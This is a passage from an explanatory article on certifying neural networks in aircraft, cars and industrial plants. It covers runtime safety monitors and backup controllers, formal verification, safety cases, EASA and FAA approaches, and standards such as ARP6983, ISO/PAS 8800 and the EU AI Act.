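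30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so it has to allow for the worst thing the network could do before the next check, which might be to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car would then cover 3 metres and reach 30.2 metres per second, from which the backup needs 76 metres. While the gap is more than about 79 metres, the network can do whatever it likes for another tenth of a second. At 79 metres the backup takes over.

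This proof takes a few lines and would be the same for a network with a billion weights. It assumes that the brakes deliver the expected deceleration and that the speed and gap readings are correct. On ice that allows only 1.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 300 metres to stop instead of 75. If a camera network estimates the gap, the monitor can be wrong whenever that network is. The monitor will also sometimes interrupt a network that was about to brake anyway, and a wider safety margin makes this more common.

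Aircraft can't stop in flight, so they need a more elaborate backup. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration built around a Boeing network. The system receives the other aircraft's position by radio. When the two aircraft are at risk of getting too close, the network and a conventional backup planner each generate a plan to avoid a conflict. A monitor predicts the other aircraft's path and its own aircraft's path under each plan, checks whether they would stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. The engineers tested the system with various angles of approach, a moving storm in the way, and a network they had deliberately made defective.

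This arrangement assumes that the other aircraft reports its position correctly and flies roughly as predicted, and that at least one of the two plans is safe. Cofer does not report how often the monitor missed a danger or rejected a good plan, which would be the most useful figures.

He also reports the results of checking the network with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. So the network had at least one real fault for a monitor to guard against, and the engineers knew about it because they had used a verifier.

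A backup can reuse existing software. For ACAS Xu, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021 to keep parts of the original lookup table for situations where the networks were not good enough. ECSS (2024), the body that writes European space standards, builds its machine learning handbook around the same general idea, which it calls a safety cage.

### Arguing that the whole system is safe

Engineers still have to explain why the network, the operating limits and the monitor are safe together. They do this in a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a widely used safety case template for learned components. Engineers using it start from the dangers of the whole system and derive requirements for the model. They then have to argue that the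 data suits those requirements, that the trained model meets them, and that it still meets them once installed.

The weak point in a safety argument is often the claim that a monitor will catch the network's mistakes. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one in 100 of them. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once every 100,000 hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the network's mistakes happen in fog, where the monitor misses half, and that it still misses one in 100 of the rest. Dangerous commands then get through about once every 17,000 hours. A monitor that uses radar to check a camera network is therefore more useful than one that uses the same camera.

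### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Whereas ordinary software assurance is meant to find errors in a design, this approach is meant to find errors in a learning process and to show that the resulting model performs well enough, generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and verifying it, which makes a W. Applicants must document where their data came from, check its labels, test the model on independent data, and show that converting it for the aircraft's computer hasn't made it worse. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models that engineers train in advance on labelled examples, and none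 at levels A or B.

One of EASA's objectives is to state a numerical bound on how well the model generalises. This looks neutral between model families, but it depends on how an applicant tries to meet it. The bound by Vapnik and Chervonenkis favours rigid models and is useless for a large image network. A bound from n independent test examples ignores the model's flexibility altogether. With probability at least 1 − δ,

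true error ≤ test error + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.2 percentage points for both a decision tree and a neural network, as long as the aircraft encounters the same conditions as in the test.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead started with individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace a slower conventional algorithm. The FAA classed it as level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and agreed with the company on what evidence would be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the network still had to meet the usual requirements. Level D is a natural place to start because the standard has few requirements for a program's internals at that level. Cofer describes such software as a black box that engineers test against its requirements.

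He also thinks that simple networks, with a few numerical inputs in known ranges, could be allowed at up to level A if engineers can show by formal methods or extremely dense testing that they do nothing unintended. Neither regulator has allowed this.

### What formal methods contributed to one network

EASA and Collins tested the use of proofs in a joint project called ForMuLA and published their report in April 2023. Their example, which Collins also submitted to the verification competition, was a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an inaccurate one doesn't immediately endanger a flight.

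The engineers turned requirements for the estimator into properties that a verifier could check. One was stability. Suppose the network predicts 200 hours of remaining life from a set of vibration readings x, each of which may be off by 2%. A stability requirement might be

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 10 hours

for every x′ within that range. Another was monotonicity as signs of wear change.

Ideally, these properties would hold for all possible readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) checked them only around each point in the test data, which existing tools could handle. They combined abstract interpretation with simulations that search for a counterexample. They left the question of how much this misses between the test points for later work.

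EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for several of the agency's key certification objectives, including stability and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. Some properties are easier to establish in other models. In a linear model, for example, the sign of a weight shows whether the output rises or falls with that input, and this monotonicity holds everywhere. Common software for boosted trees can enforce monotonicity during training. Engineers can also build monotonic networks, for instance by forbidding negative weights, but this restricts what the network can learn.

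### Rules still in draft

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work alongside them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the proposal as the first of two steps, to be followed by a second proposal to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The rules were not yet in force in September 2026, when AVweb reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond.

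In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft of its third concept paper, which gives technical guidance ahead of formal rules. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

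Aircraft makers need the American and European authorities to accept the same evidence, or they will have to certify everything twice. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have therefore had a joint committee working on machine learning since 2019. Its main standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. The first issue (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. Reinforcement learning is left for a second issue.

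The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about the timetable, while the FAA thought the draft focused too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on the model they install. The FAA's complaint seems fair, since a careful process can still produce a network that steers an aircraft the wrong way.

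### Cars, factories and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the safety of AI in cars. It supplements one standard for faults in a car's electronics and another for dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera system failing to detect a pedestrian. It calls for a safety argument covering the AI component, including its data and its behaviour after release.

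The process industry, which includes chemical plants, is further behind. Its standard, IEC 61511, covers safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the standard doesn't address the use of neural networks in these systems. A plant could still use a network for its ordinary controls, with a conventional shutdown system as a backup.

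Fink and colleagues say that ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a workflow in which a safety engineer states what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into limits on physical quantities, and a specialist writes those limits in a form that a verifier accepts. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory, engineers wanted to know whether a network controlling a cooling tower could ever choose a fan speed in a certain range. They could use a verifier to try to prove that it never does. They would welcome a counterexample, because it would be an input that produces a speed in the desired range.

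Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies across industries, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, but doesn't set numerical thresholds or require a proof. The requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

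The Act covers aircraft and cars through their existing safety laws instead of applying Article 15 to them directly. EASA (2026) describes its proposed rules as its response to the Act for aviation.

### Do the rules treat model families differently?

| Document | Does it distinguish between model families? |
|---|---|
| DO-178C | No, but small trees are much easier to trace and test |
| EASA's proposed rules | No, they distinguish between ways of learning |
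| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | No, the same limits apply to all trained models |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No, it covers AI components in general |
| ISO/IEC 5469 | Indirectly, by whether existing safety methods are enough for a technology |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Yes, it covers only neural networks |
| IEC 61511 | It does not consider neural networks for safety functions |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, but purely hand-written rules fall outside the Act |

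Rules that apply equally to every type of model can still favour simple ones. EASA wants engineers to be able to explain a model's behaviour, and expects extra safety measures where they can't fully do so. A shallow decision tree needs no separate explanation method, while a neural network that processes camera images may need several and still not be fully explained.

ISO/IEC 24029, the one standards series written specifically for neural networks, doesn't cover tree ensembles, even though they can be just as vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

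By contrast, the draft aviation standard restricts even models that need little caution. Suppose one engineer writes the toy brake's three-leaf tree by hand and another gets the same tree by training. A reviewer could check either tree in a minute. The first engineer can follow DO-178C up to level A, but the draft standard covers the second engineer's tree only up to level C because it was trained.
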